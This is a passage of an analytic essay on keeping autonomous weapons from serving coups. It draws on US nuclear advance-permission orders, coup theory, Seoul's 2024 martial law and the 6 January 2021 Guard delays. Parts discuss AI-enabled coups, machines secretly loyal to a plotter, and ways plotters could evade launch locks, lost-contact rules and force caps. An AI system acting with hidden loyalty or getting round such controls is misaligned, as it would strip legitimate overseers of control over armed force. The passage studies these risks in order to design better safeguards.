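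| Imminent missile attack from the sea | None, if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Major assault on major American forces abroad or at sea | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |
| Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States | Every effort | The Soviet Union |

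Bundy attributed the difference to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was much less serious when they would hit only military forces. The summary was politically awkward because Johnson had said in a speech that he alone controlled nuclear weapons. He was replying to Barry Goldwater, his opponent in that year's election, who had been talking about advance permission. Bundy advised Johnson to admit that instructions existed for special emergencies, but Johnson never corrected the record.

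Until October 1968, the orders, code-named "Furtherance", called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, shows that the order applied whichever country had attacked, and even if the attack was accidental or conventional.

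Bundy's summary did not mention China. The permission may have named one enemy while the war plan that commanders would have carried out included two, though Burr finds the relationship between the orders and the plans unclear. The plan certainly covered both countries at first. Ellsberg recalls that in 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated it would kill 325 million people in the Soviet Union and China within six months. David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected that it was "unfair" to attack China if China had done nothing. A later version let the president hold back strikes on any one country, but the 1964 orders apparently gave no such instruction to commanders acting in his absence, so they would have had less choice than he did over which countries to attack.

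On 14 October 1968 Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended a change. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, told him that the existing arrangement "was dangerous", and Johnson approved new orders the next day. The new orders let commanders make a limited response against the country responsible, which mattered most if the attack was small or accidental, though Burr found no record of what "limited" meant. Commanders were to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

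The later history is largely secret. According to Feaver and Geers in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, the United States reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the permissions. But the National Security Archive notes that the researcher Bruce Blair found signs that the practice continued at least into the late 1980s. Knight-Boyle describes the permissions as withdrawn, but the public record does not show exactly when that happened.

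### Why presidents took the risk

The clearest reason for advance permission was speed. The Department of Defense (1956) told Eisenhower that a practice alert in June 1955 had shown that paperwork could seriously delay the transfer of bombs to the military from the civilian agency that held them. The exercise involved no enemy interference, and a real attack would have left only minutes for the harder decision of whether to use the bombs.

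The larger fear was that one strike on Washington could leave the arsenal intact but nobody able to order its use. Feaver and Geers compare ways to prevent this. The legal line of succession runs through members of Congress and the cabinet, few of whom would know the war plans, and an attack might kill many of them at once. Passing command automatically down through the military would be legally doubtful and could produce several acting presidents if communications kept failing and returning. Networks tough enough to survive any attack would cost too much, even if engineers could build them. Advance permission cost almost nothing and left the legal authority with the president.

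Commanders also had reason to fear losing their weapons before they could use them, and the phrase about preserving a commander's force allowed for that. Eisenhower was very confident that his generals would obey the conditions, but not all of them talked as if they would. In 1957 Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. None of the triggers made public from the 1959 instructions covers such a strike.

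### How a lock and a standing order fit together

Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO in June 1962 and for Minuteman missiles in August 1963, according to the dates in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. Advance permission was in force on both dates. The two policies were compatible because a president can give out a lock's code in advance.

Feaver and Geers explain that advance permission cannot depend on a code that only the president can send, because it is meant for a day when nobody can reach the president. The commander must already have everything needed to issue a proper launch order, so he can make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below him. Launch officers would turn their keys for his message as readily as for the president's, so advance permission increases the number of people whom the two-person rule does not check.

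Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, argues more broadly that all nuclear states delegate at some point. Delegation here means giving forces the physical ability to use the weapons, regardless of who has the formal right. Some states do this in peacetime. A British missile submarine, for example, carries everything its crew needs to launch. Pakistan appears to keep tight central control in peacetime but would probably hand control of its short-range missiles to field commanders early in a war with India, before Indian attacks could cut its communications. Each brigadier with a missile battery might then have to decide alone whether the country's survival was at stake. China seems likely to give its missile units the ability to fire only when it orders them to launch.

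As a universal rule, this claim is close to true by definition, because somebody must eventually be able to fire. In the Chinese case, delegation happens with the launch order, so it is simply a discrete authorization. Narang also concedes that South Africa and Israel might never have given their armed forces the ability to fire, and that outsiders mostly infer how these systems work from a country's strategy. The argument about timing is more useful. A state can control its weapons tightly for decades and then loosen that control within days, when officers are under the most stress and have the least practice. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, also argues that delegating early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely. Peacetime behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how a lock will work in war, whether on a missile or a fleet of drones.

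### A failure, or a risk that presidents managed?

Pessimists can argue from this history that the nuclear model failed even for nuclear weapons. Their use was extremely rare, the stakes were extremely high, and presidents cared intensely about control. Presidents still issued standing orders, and a commander in the Pacific passed his permission further down the chain of command. Two of the most senior officials in Washington saw the danger by early 1963, yet Johnson renewed the orders in 1964 and nobody removed the automatic attack on China until 1968. On this view, a defence ministry is unlikely to keep thousands of patrol orders narrow when a president could not do so with a permission that covered four emergencies.

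Narrow, conditional delegation is arguably manageable. No commander ever used the permission. Eisenhower excluded minor incidents, and the authority lapsed when contact was restored. The Joint Chiefs restricted it around Florida during the Cuban missile crisis, and Johnson's advisers eventually fixed its most dangerous provision.

The absence of a disaster is only limited evidence that the orders were safe, because no attack of the kind they described ever came. Nobody knows how a general would have read "major" during a real battle, or whether he would have handed back his authority when the telephone worked again. Feaver and Geers expect that handing it back would be difficult in a fast-moving crisis. Commanders did live with frequent communication failures for years without treating one as an excuse to fire. That is evidence of restraint, but it comes from a small group of senior officers,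 some personally briefed, who were waiting for an event that none of them could have mistaken for routine.

Both readings therefore leave the argument against copying launch locks largely intact. The nuclear permission was tolerable mostly because its trigger was rare. The border drones' trigger, a vehicle crossing a strip of land, may occur many times a day, and their permission has no natural end, whereas the nuclear permission ended when the president could be reached by telephone again.

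Cyber defence is a closer comparison, since attacks on American networks are almost constant. Feaver and Geers conclude that advance permission there should mostly cover defensive acts. A program can block malicious data without knowing who sent it, whereas a counterattack requires knowing whom to hit. Eisenhower made a similar distinction between weapons that would explode over the sea and weapons that would kill civilians. The same approach to autonomous forces would give broad standing permission to machines that shoot down incoming drones and much narrower permission to machines that stop people on roads.

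The condition about lost contact should not be copied for autonomous forces. It made sense for nuclear commanders because their orders had to survive the president's death. But a plotter who commanded armed machines at home could meet the condition by cutting their link to the people who approve their orders. Losing contact should instead reduce what those machines are permitted to do, for instance by sending them back to base after an hour. An army at war would object that any enemy with a jammer could then send the army's drones home, so the rule would probably have to differ between the front and the capital.

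## Why coups succeed through positioning and signalling

PALs and advance permissions both govern when someone may fire. A lock on firing protects a government from its own forces only if coup plotters have to fire to win. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that they usually win by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won.

### Joining the side that will win

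Singh starts with an officer who hears that a coup has begun but does not know which units have joined. If he picks the wrong side, he may face a firing squad or lead his soldiers into a fight against their own comrades. He is safest doing what most other officers will do, so he tries to predict their choices while they try to predict his. Game theorists call this a coordination game, which Singh, quoted on the political science website Good Authority, defines as one in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing".

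In her review of the book for The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz notes that Singh uses the battle of the sexes, a textbook game in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. The table applies the game to two majors, with invented payoffs. Major A would prefer the government to stay in power and Major B would prefer the plotters to win, but both most want to avoid fighting each other.

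| | B stays with the government | B joins the plotters |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays with the government** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | Both get 0 |
| **A joins the plotters** | Both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

Two outcomes are stable, because neither major gains by switching alone if both stay or if both join. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will join the plotters. Staying is worth 3(1 − p) to A on average, and joining is worth 2p, so A does better by joining once p is above 60%. For B the threshold is 40%. The plotters therefore don't have to change A's politics. If his estimate starts at 50%, they only have to raise it by a little more than ten points.

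This explains why plotters rush to the radio station. A broadcast reaches all the officers at once, and each of them knows that the others have heard it too. Singh thinks the wording matters as much as the transmitter. He argues that plotters should claim that the army is behind them and that resistance has ended, and leave out their grievances. He blames the failure of Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela on a garbled message. In Filan's (2025) interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, describes how the same trick works in a closed room. The plotters call the top commanders together and announce that everyone present supports the coup. When nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence as proof of their support.

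### Battles, elections and Singh's evidence

Singh was arguing against two older views. The first, which draws on Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État*, treats a coup as a battle that the more skilful side wins, although Luttwak describes guns as "an aid to persuasion". The second treats a coup as a violent election that goes to the side with more supporters among the people who matter. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, summarizes Singh's replies. Both sides want to rule the country, so they avoid wrecking it and usually give up when they start to lose. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed also told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose.

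Singh's statistics cover every known military coup attempt from 1950 to 2000. Generals succeed most often, followed by middle-ranking officers, then junior officers and enlisted men. Singh reasons that a general can control what other officers hear, and that his claim to have the army behind him is easier to believe. But as Sutton's (2016) review *Seizing Power* points out, a general can also call on more firepower, so the pattern also fits the view of coups as battles. The statistics alone do not settle the question, and Singh's case rests more on his interviews.

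Seven of the coups Singh studied closely took place in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. In the first, three lieutenants with about 120 men took the broadcasting house in Accra and announced that they had seized power. Singh thinks they came close to succeeding because the confusion discouraged senior officers from opposing them. Rabinowitz replies that the coup collapsed when loyal middle-ranking officers arrested the plotters, which suggests that loyalty mattered more than messaging.

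Fourteen months earlier, other plotters had taken the same station with far fewer men and overthrown President Kwame Nkrumah. In Modern Ghana's *Aftermath of the February 24, 1966 Coup. Nkrumah Description of events*, Nkrumah wrote that only eight of the 124 soldiers sent to seize the station got through, and that the victory announcement was premature because his guards were still fighting an hour later. The two coups suggest that a broadcast works only if it is believable. In 1966 the police had already rounded up most of the ministers, whereas the lieutenants of 1967 held little except a radio station.

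In Moscow in August 1991, coup plotters lost to Boris Yeltsin even though they had the support of the top commanders and far more troops. Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were isolated old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey and called off the attack on the parliament building at the last moment.

Orbach finds Singh's theory useful but too sweeping, because Singh draws his detailed cases only from Ghana and the Soviet Union and dismisses ideology too quickly. In February 1936 more than a thousand Japanese soldiers under junior officers occupied central Tokyo, and some generals were inclined to help them. The emperor then ordered the army to put down the revolt, and because officers regarded him as divine, nobody important could keep supporting it. This could also fit Singh's theory, since every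 officer learned from the order what all the others would do. But the order worked only because officers already shared the belief that the emperor's word was final.

Radio stations also matter less than they used to. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a major television station, yet President Erdoğan reached the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Aslan (2020), in *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed*, compares this attempt with three earlier Turkish ones, of which only the 1960 coup succeeded, and finds that the coordination model still explains them well. If plotters can no longer control the news, what people can see for themselves, such as which vehicles are parked outside the parliament, should matter more.

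### How much blood, and how many soldiers

In *Will there be blood?*, De Bruin (2019) finds that people died in just under half of 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, and that coups led by senior officers were less bloody than those led by junior officers and enlisted men. Together with Singh's finding on rank, this means that the plots most likely to succeed are also the ones that least need to shoot. A firing lock would therefore mainly hinder junior officers, whose coups usually fail even without one.

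A coup has no minimum number of soldiers, and some may need fewer than the sixty in Dahomey. De Bruin writes in a later book that plotters who have agreed enough in advance may need no visible troop movements, because they can just announce that they have taken power (quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*).

Many rulers create a second armed force, such as a presidential guard or a militarized police, to balance the army. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) finds, partly from sixteen case studies, that this makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. The second force works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, rather than by making it harder for plotters to coordinate, as Singh's theory might suggest. Members of a presidential guard expect to lose their positions under a new regime, so they may fight without waiting to see what others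 do.

Capturing the leader also helps plotters. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews, 2025) finds that coups are more likely to succeed when plotters do so, though this may be partly because plotters who are already winning find the leader easier to catch. The capture is an arrest, which plotters can make without firing a shot.

This research has a large gap on self-coups. *A Coup At the Capitol?* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, 2022) lists the definitions that scholars use, and almost all the modern ones, including Singh's, exclude self-coups because they require an attempt to remove the government. Singh's own first Ghanaian case, from 1975, is a ruler's purge of his officers, and Rabinowitz objects that this was not a coup. The success rates and death counts therefore provide little direct evidence about the situation that joint approval of a president's orders is meant to prevent.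 The best recent evidence on that situation comes from Seoul.

### Seoul, 3 December 2024

On the evening of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea called eleven cabinet members to his office. The law required the cabinet to deliberate before he could declare martial law. Several of those present, including the prime minister, later testified that Yoon merely informed them of his decision. He failed to call nine other members or told them too late to attend, according to Kim's (2026) *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. Yoon then declared martial law on late-night television. Courts later found that he had falsified the proclamation to hide the missing deliberation and then destroyed the document.

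South Korea already had a multi-person rule for this decision. The rule failed because the president chose whom to invite to the meeting and when, and because troops moved before anyone outside the meeting could check whether it was valid.

Choi's (2026) Korean court report *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* describes what the commanders did next. General Park An-su, the army chief, became martial law commander and issued a decree banning all political activity. He asked the police chief to close the National Assembly, and officers then stopped everyone, including its members, from entering. Troops from the Special Warfare Command and the Capital Defense Command went to the Assembly. Other units went to the National Election Commission to seize its servers and detain its staff. Yeo In-hyung, who ran military counterintelligence, had written a memo listing fourteen people to arrest and describing how to detain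 them. Yoon told Lee Jin-woo, the head of the Capital Defense Command, to have the lawmakers carried out of the chamber one by one, and Lee passed on an order to do so.

The operation went badly from the start. Some special forces had to cross restricted airspace over the capital by helicopter. Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defense Command later said he refused three requests to let them through because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. The troops lost about forty minutes before someone higher up gave permission.

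Many soldiers did as little as they could. Lee had told his troops to go unarmed, and Park had forbidden the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds. The court counted both orders in the generals' favour at sentencing, but it attributed the absence of direct force in Lee's part of the operation to field commanders and soldiers who carried out their task passively, and to citizens who resisted. Members of the Assembly broke through the cordon of soldiers and police. Shortly after one in the morning, less than three hours after the declaration, all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law, well above the majority of the 300 members that the constitution requires. The cabinet lifted the decree before dawn.

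In Singh's terms, the vote was a public signal backed by law, so each officer could now assume that the others knew the order was finished. The forty minutes may have mattered a good deal, because the soldiers were racing the lawmakers to the chamber.

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and on 19 February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He says his martial law decree was a lawful use of presidential power. Prosecutors have asked for the death penalty, and the appeal verdict is due on 26 January 2027 (Hwang, 2026, *Two years after martial law*). In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence, his first to become final, for offences that included bypassing the cabinet and using his security service to resist arrest. In November the court ruled for the first time that the declaration was itself an insurrection,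 although it sent the former prime minister's fifteen-year sentence back to a lower court (Hong, 2026, *그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나*).

The five generals who commanded the units involved received sentences of between nine and eighteen years in September 2026. In October another court acquitted eight lower-ranking officers. One had commanded the helicopters, and the judges found too little evidence that he knew the operation's purpose. Another had sent paratroopers to the election commission. His orders were to keep anyone from removing the servers, and the court thought he could have believed them lawful, according to Choi's (2026) *계엄 전 '햄버거집 회동' 고급 장교 8명, 1심서 전원 무죄*. A third had asked military lawyers to review his orders, objected to his superior several times, and told his men not to enter the building. Prosecutors argued that the court should have judged what the officers understood over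 the whole night, not only when they received their first order.

Yoon's plan for martial law may have begun with sending drones across the border into North Korea. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years, down from 30, for the incursions. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports the court's finding that they were meant to provoke the North and so create a pretext for martial law.

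### What a lock on firing would miss

If every weapon in Seoul that night had carried a lock that two judges had to open, hardly anything would have changed. Troops could still have occupied the Assembly's grounds and the election commission, police could still have blocked the gates, and arrest teams could still have gone out with their list. The generals had in effect imposed a weak version of the lock themselves by forbidding tasers and blanks, and the courts still ruled the operation an insurrection.

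Surveillance would also have gone ahead. A plotter who wants to detain fourteen politicians must first find them, and drones with cameras are good at that. The border fleet could follow a legislator's car with the same software it uses to follow a smuggler's, without needing to fire.

Locks are even less effective against inaction. A coup by a small force succeeds only if many larger units stay in their barracks. Those units need no permission to stay there, so no approver sees a request.

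The airspace rule had some effect because it covered movement and made someone outside the operation ask what the flight was for. Pilots and air defence crews routinely needed the rule, so it was already in force that night, and nobody could have abolished it in advance without attracting attention. Its weakness was that a higher headquarters could grant the same permission. If the flight had needed approval from a court or an Assembly committee, the helicopters might not have arrived before the vote.

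But the acquittals show how hard it would be to approve movements correctly. An order to stop people from removing servers sounds like routine protection, and a judge reading it at eleven at night would probably have signed it. The facts that revealed its purpose, such as the decree and the closed gates, were not in the order. Some units had also left before the decree appeared, so anyone approving their departure would have known even less.

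### Does the threat survive the lock?

The strongest defence of the firing lock is that soldiers outside a parliament frighten people because they might shoot. If everyone knows the soldiers cannot shoot, legislators can walk past them. That is roughly what happened in Seoul, where commanders had put restrictions on weapons, although the lawmakers could not have been sure of this as they pushed through.

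In the payoff table, the zeros stand for a fight between the two majors. Suppose both know that the weapons on each side are locked, so choosing opposite sides leads only to an unpleasant standoff, worth 1 to each. Then A, who favours the government, joins the plotters only if he thinks the chance that B will join is above 67%, up from 60%. If the standoff is mild enough to be worth 2 to each, A has no reason to join at any probability, and B has no reason to stay. Each follows his own preference, so the coup works like the violent election that Singh rejected as a model, but without the violence, which would be much better for a popular government.

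A firing lock could help against a coup even if nobody intended to fire, but only if officers and legislators know about the lock and believe that the plotter cannot open it. In a self-coup, people will suspect that the president controls the approvers, and that suspicion may keep them at home. The plotter must also have no other way to hurt people. One platoon of loyal soldiers with rifles would restore the threat, and a heavy vehicle can injure someone without a gun. Limiting the machines' ammunition might make the restriction easier to believe, since it is easier to verify that ammunition is missing than that the plotter lacks a code.

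A visible lock also restricts the defenders. Machines guarding the legislature could not fire on a rebel battalion until the approvers gave permission, and rebels could try to capture the approvers first. This is a serious drawback, given De Bruin's finding that resistance defeats coups.

### When machines replace the guessing officers

Singh's mechanism depends on people not knowing what others will do, and machines could remove that uncertainty. If every robot in an army obeys whoever holds valid command codes, the holder doesn't need to persuade the robots that others have joined. The radio broadcast would matter only for the public and the remaining human soldiers, and the coup would look more like Luttwak's battle, with almost nobody to fight.

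Officers who each command a small group of machines, as Davidson and colleagues propose, would still have to guess at one another's choices, so Singh's account would still apply. But officers with obedient robots could be sure that their own units would act, unlike the commanders in Moscow, who hesitated because they feared that their soldiers would disobey, and those in Seoul, whose soldiers dawdled. Some engineers therefore want to build refusal into the machines.

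Davidson argues in Filan's interview that a plotter would need only 10% of the machines to be secretly loyal to him, if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. The 10% would take the buildings while the rest stood aside, as most of an army does in a successful coup.

A launch lock does nothing by default when nobody answers, which is dangerous during a coup. The approvers might be under arrest or cut off, and machines that follow the same rule would stand still while disloyal ones moved. A rule that sends machines back to base when they lose contact protects against a plotter who wants to use them, but it helps a plotter who only wants them out of the way.

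A government could reduce this danger by putting some machines under a different set of approvers, for example a small force that guards the legislature and answers to its speaker. This would be a form of the balancing that De Bruin studied. De Bruin found that the risk of a coup attempt rises in the year after a ruler creates a new armed counterweight, but cannot rule out that rulers create them because they already expect a coup. De Bruin also found that an armed counterweight makes an attempt more likely to grow into a civil war.

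## Mission assignment as the checkpoint

Machines that surround a parliament without firing a shot still need an order to go there. Several recent proposals therefore place the checkpoint at mission assignment. People would approve where a group of machines goes, what it does there and for how long, and the machines would decide each step within the mission.

A single mission approval grants a standing authorization, which partly solves the staffing problem. If the 500 border drones worked in groups of ten under week-long orders, the approvers would read about seven orders a day. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that asking a person to approve or veto a single strike comes far too late in the process anyway.

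Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that people always control an autonomous weapon in the sense that they design it, give it a task and choose when and where to use it. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons sets out who must approve their development but gives commanders little guidance on using them, and it uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to spell out what a staff must do before activating a weapon. If trained and certified people have planned a lawful attack in the normal way, he thinks they have exercised enough judgment and nobody needs to approve individual shots.

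### What the order would contain

Deveraux suggests a checklist covering flight paths, the areas where a machine may attack, the targets it may attack in each phase of an operation, and how long it may go without human contact. In 2023 a UN group of government experts asked for similar limits on targets, duration, area and scale. An order for ten of the border drones might look like this (the details are invented):

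| Part of the order | Example | What would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Stop vehicles that cross the strip and report them | The approvers' reading of the order |
| Place | A strip 40 km long and 5 km deep | A geofence stored in each machine |
| Duration | Seven days | A clock that sends the machine home |
| Number | Ten machines, listed by serial number | Each machine's check that the order lists it |
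| Permitted force | Block the road, no shooting | Weapons rules and a lock on the gun |
| Lost contact | Stay in the strip for an hour, then return to base | Software in each machine |

Each machine would reject an order that lacked a required signature, and it could check its serial number, its position and the date just as mechanically. It has no such simple check for the task, so that line depends on the people who read the order, and they may stop reading closely. *Losing the Loop*, a 2026 scale of military autonomy from the American defence institute INSS, includes a level at which machines act alone within defined missions and people exercise their authority beforehand. It warns that at this level people may defer to a system because it seems reliable, and responsibility may spread so widely that nobody clearly holds it.

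In 2026 Forethought listed joint approval, force caps and geofencing as ways to make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opponents, which was not Deveraux's purpose. Forethought points out that in the United States only the Pentagon directive governs these weapons, and the government could rescind it at any time. It suggests putting limits into the defence and intelligence bills that Congress must pass every year. It also concedes that such rules may slow the adoption of military AI, and it prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly. Others have yet to work out the details of these proposals. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, offered funding to work out suitable chains of command for networks of autonomous weapons.

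A cap on the force one person may command has to include machines he controls through deputies and cover the total across all his missions. Otherwise, he could collect a large force through several small orders. A second cap could limit how many armed machines may be in one place, whoever commands them. If the limit were twenty within two kilometres of the legislature, a plotter could not assemble sixty there by moving them one at a time. Somebody outside the chain of command would have to keep the count and be able to stop the twenty-first machine.

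Davidson and colleagues suggest a stricter geographic limit, which they call speculative. Under it, fully autonomous weapons could fire only abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, and only human soldiers would deal with an insurrection by citizens. They warn that such a rule could have dangerous edge cases. The border strip is an obvious one, because the people in the vehicles may be citizens, foreigners or both. The rule also restricts only firing, so, like a lock on the gun, it would need a separate limit on movement.

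The two camps disagree most about who should give approval. Forethought wants several approvers, while Deveraux warns against keeping the decision too high in the chain of command, because a weapon that only the defense secretary can release is no longer much use to a battalion. He would let divisions or larger commands release weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and let brigades or even battalions release less controversial ones.

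### Why armies leave the details to subordinates

Deveraux's worry has a long history. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) traces it to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena. Prussian officers had realized that a commander in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and that he could respond in time only if he had the authority to decide. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, promoted *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics. A superior gave his subordinate a goal, the means to reach it and a time limit, and the subordinate decided how to reach it. The German army wrote the method into its regulations in 1888.

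Moltke thought a general who kept intervening would take on other people's work until he could no longer do it all. In instructions quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*, he advised commanders of large units to order no more than absolutely necessary, and to write shorter and more general orders the higher their rank.

American doctrine now calls this approach mission command. Superiors state the aim, and subordinates decide how to reach it. An order specifies who is to do what, when, where and, above all, why. The Army manual's main reason for this approach is that no single person knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to direct a battle in detail. Practice has lagged behind doctrine. While the Army was revising the manual, General Stephen Townsend, then head of its training command, said many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", according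 to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*.

Mission command is mostly compatible with joint approval of missions, because both leave the method to whoever carries out the order. Under the manual, commanders should reserve some decisions for themselves and consider legal and ethical ambiguity when deciding how tightly to control a unit. An order sending armed machines into the capital would be highly ambiguous, both legally and ethically, so an officer trained in mission command could accept a requirement for high-level approval.

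The conflict starts when the situation changes. ADP 6-0 requires subordinates to depart from their orders if they cannot reach their commander or an opportunity is about to pass. If they are unsure whether to ask first, they should act, as long as they stay within the commander's intent. The manual's example is the night of 9 July 1943, when high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups fought on anyway because they knew the purpose of the invasion.

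This duty would undermine joint approval if it applied to machines. Suppose several people sign an order for a patrol on the border strip, and the drones may leave the strip whenever they infer that the commander's purpose requires it. The signers have then approved whatever the drones infer. The manual also makes this freedom depend on trust, which soldiers build through years of shared training and experience. A machine's record is weaker evidence that it can be trusted because, as ARI points out, engineers train modern AI systems instead of programming them, and nobody can reliably predict how they will behave in conditions unlike their training.

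The opposite risk is that senior leaders will use machines to take back decisions from their subordinates. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an article from the Marine Corps University, warns that new technology may tempt political leaders and top commanders to bypass their staffs and the officers below them, which could end mission command. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* considers a historical reason to expect this. If mission command arose partly because armies had begun to move faster than orders could reach them, fast digital links may remove the need for it.

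Mission command spreads power only when the subordinates are people, so a plotter would benefit from replacing them with autonomous systems. This is a good reason to keep human officers in the chain of command, even if a panel must also approve the larger missions.

### When the link fails

Remote approval needs a working radio link, and modern armies attack those links. In Ukraine, both sides jam the signals between drones and their pilots and trace the pilots' positions to kill them. The defence analyst Paul Scharre writes in Foreign Affairs (2024) that autonomous drones are so valuable because the enemy has to find and destroy the drones themselves. If each change of plan needed new signatures from a distant headquarters, an army would lose much of that advantage.

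The Pentagon's current rule is a compromise. According to Deveraux, an American autonomous weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must contact a person rather than give itself a new mission, and if it cannot reach anyone, it must destroy itself or return to base. Deveraux notes that this puts an extra burden on units that rely on such weapons under enemy jamming.

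That burden seems manageable for a mission approved in advance. The approvers sign before launch, while the link still works. If the link is later jammed, a machine that stays within its limits can continue its mission but cannot get approval for a new one. That restriction matters little if the target is a fixed ammunition depot, but a great deal if it is a column of vehicles that has just turned onto another road. For more flexibility, the approvers could sign for two or three alternative missions and let the machine choose among them, but their approval would then specify less precisely what the machine will do.

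Domestic orders could be much stricter, because police and border drones are rarely jammed in peacetime and would seldom have to return to base for lack of a link. Only the machines that guard the legislature would need an exception.

### Washington, 6 January 2021

The American government used something close to a mission checkpoint with human troops in January 2021. The District of Columbia has no governor, so the head of its National Guard, Major General William Walker, answered to the president through the defense secretary and the Army secretary. The Guard agreed to lend the city a few hundred unarmed members, mostly to direct traffic, for the protests planned for 6 January.

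On 4 January Christopher Miller, the acting defense secretary, signed a memorandum that barred the Guard from issuing weapons, batons, helmets or body armour without his personal authorization. The next day Ryan McCarthy, the Army secretary, sent Walker a second memorandum. Only McCarthy could approve the use of the Guard's small reaction force, and he required a concept of operations, a plan of what the troops would do, first. Walker later testified that he needed permission to move his people from one traffic post to another.

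Together the memoranda limited the Guard's tasks, where it could operate and what force it could use, much as the table does for the border drones. Only two senior officials could change those limits. Their purpose was also similar. Miller told a House committee in May 2021 that talk of a military coup had made him more concerned about limiting what the Guard did.

Requests for help began before the crowd broke into the Capitol. According to The War Zone's *Bureaucracy And Chaos Strangled The Military's Response To The Capitol Riot*, Steven Sund, the chief of the Capitol Police, first asked for the Guard just before 1 p.m., through the board that oversees his force. At 1:34 McCarthy took a call from the city's mayor, Muriel Bowser, and he later told investigators it was clear to him that the Pentagon needed to help. At 1:49 Sund called Walker directly.

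Lieutenant General Walter Piatt, the director of the Army staff, then recommended refusing the request. He later told investigators that the Army feared that "military assets would be employed without military command". Sund recalled another objection, to the "optics" of Guard members standing in a line with the Capitol behind them. The Washington Times (2024) reports both remarks. McCarthy went to the city's police headquarters to draw up the plan. *Pentagon Didn't Delay Aid to the Besieged Capitol on Jan. 6* (2021) reported that additional soldiers deployed more than three hours after the calls for help.

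Investigators have disagreed ever since about who was to blame. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Defense's Role, Responsibilities, and Actions* (2021), which drew on about 24.6 gigabytes of emails and documents, concluded that senior officials had acted reasonably in the circumstances and "did not delay or obstruct" the response. According to The Washington Times (2024), a House subcommittee accused the office in 2024 of leaving out evidence that contradicted this conclusion. The House committee that had investigated the attack earlier, under the Democrats, thought miscommunication was a more likely cause than deliberate delay.

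The most disputed detail is whether McCarthy called Walker at about 4:35 p.m. to say that the Guard could go. The inspector general found that he did. Walker denies it and has demanded a retraction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former DC National Guard chief demands retraction of Pentagon inspector general report*. Colonel Earl Matthews, who was Walker's lawyer that day, supports Walker in *An Analysis of a Recent DoD Inspector General Investigation and Other Matters* (2021), drawing on the notes and emails of Guard officers who were with Walker.

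In a March 2026 letter, the Republican chairman of the Select Subcommittee to Investigate the Remaining Questions Surrounding January 6, 2021 (2026) asked the Pentagon for a corrected report. He blamed the restrictions imposed before 6 January for "command paralysis" among the Pentagon's leaders. He also noted McCarthy's own testimony that a member of McCarthy's staff made the calls, and complained that nobody had ever produced the concept of operations.

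All of these parties have an interest in the answer. The inspector general's office belongs to the Defense Department, the Guard officers were defending their own conduct, and House Republicans have reason to blame the Pentagon rather than the White House. But the dispute over the call concerns only about half an hour, because Walker says the approval reached him shortly after five. Even if the inspector general's time is right, Walker waited two hours and 46 minutes after Sund called him directly. Some of that delay came from hesitant officials and some from real planning, and the records don't show how much came from each. The memoranda do explain why Walker could not send his people while others argued.

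In Seoul, the airspace rule delayed troops sent to stop the legislature from voting, and the forty minutes helped the legislators. In Washington, a similar requirement delayed troops sent to rescue the legislature while a crowd that had not sought permission occupied the building. A mission checkpoint delays whichever side has to request approval, and in a coup that may well be the defenders, because the plotters may already hold a mission that puts their machines in the city.

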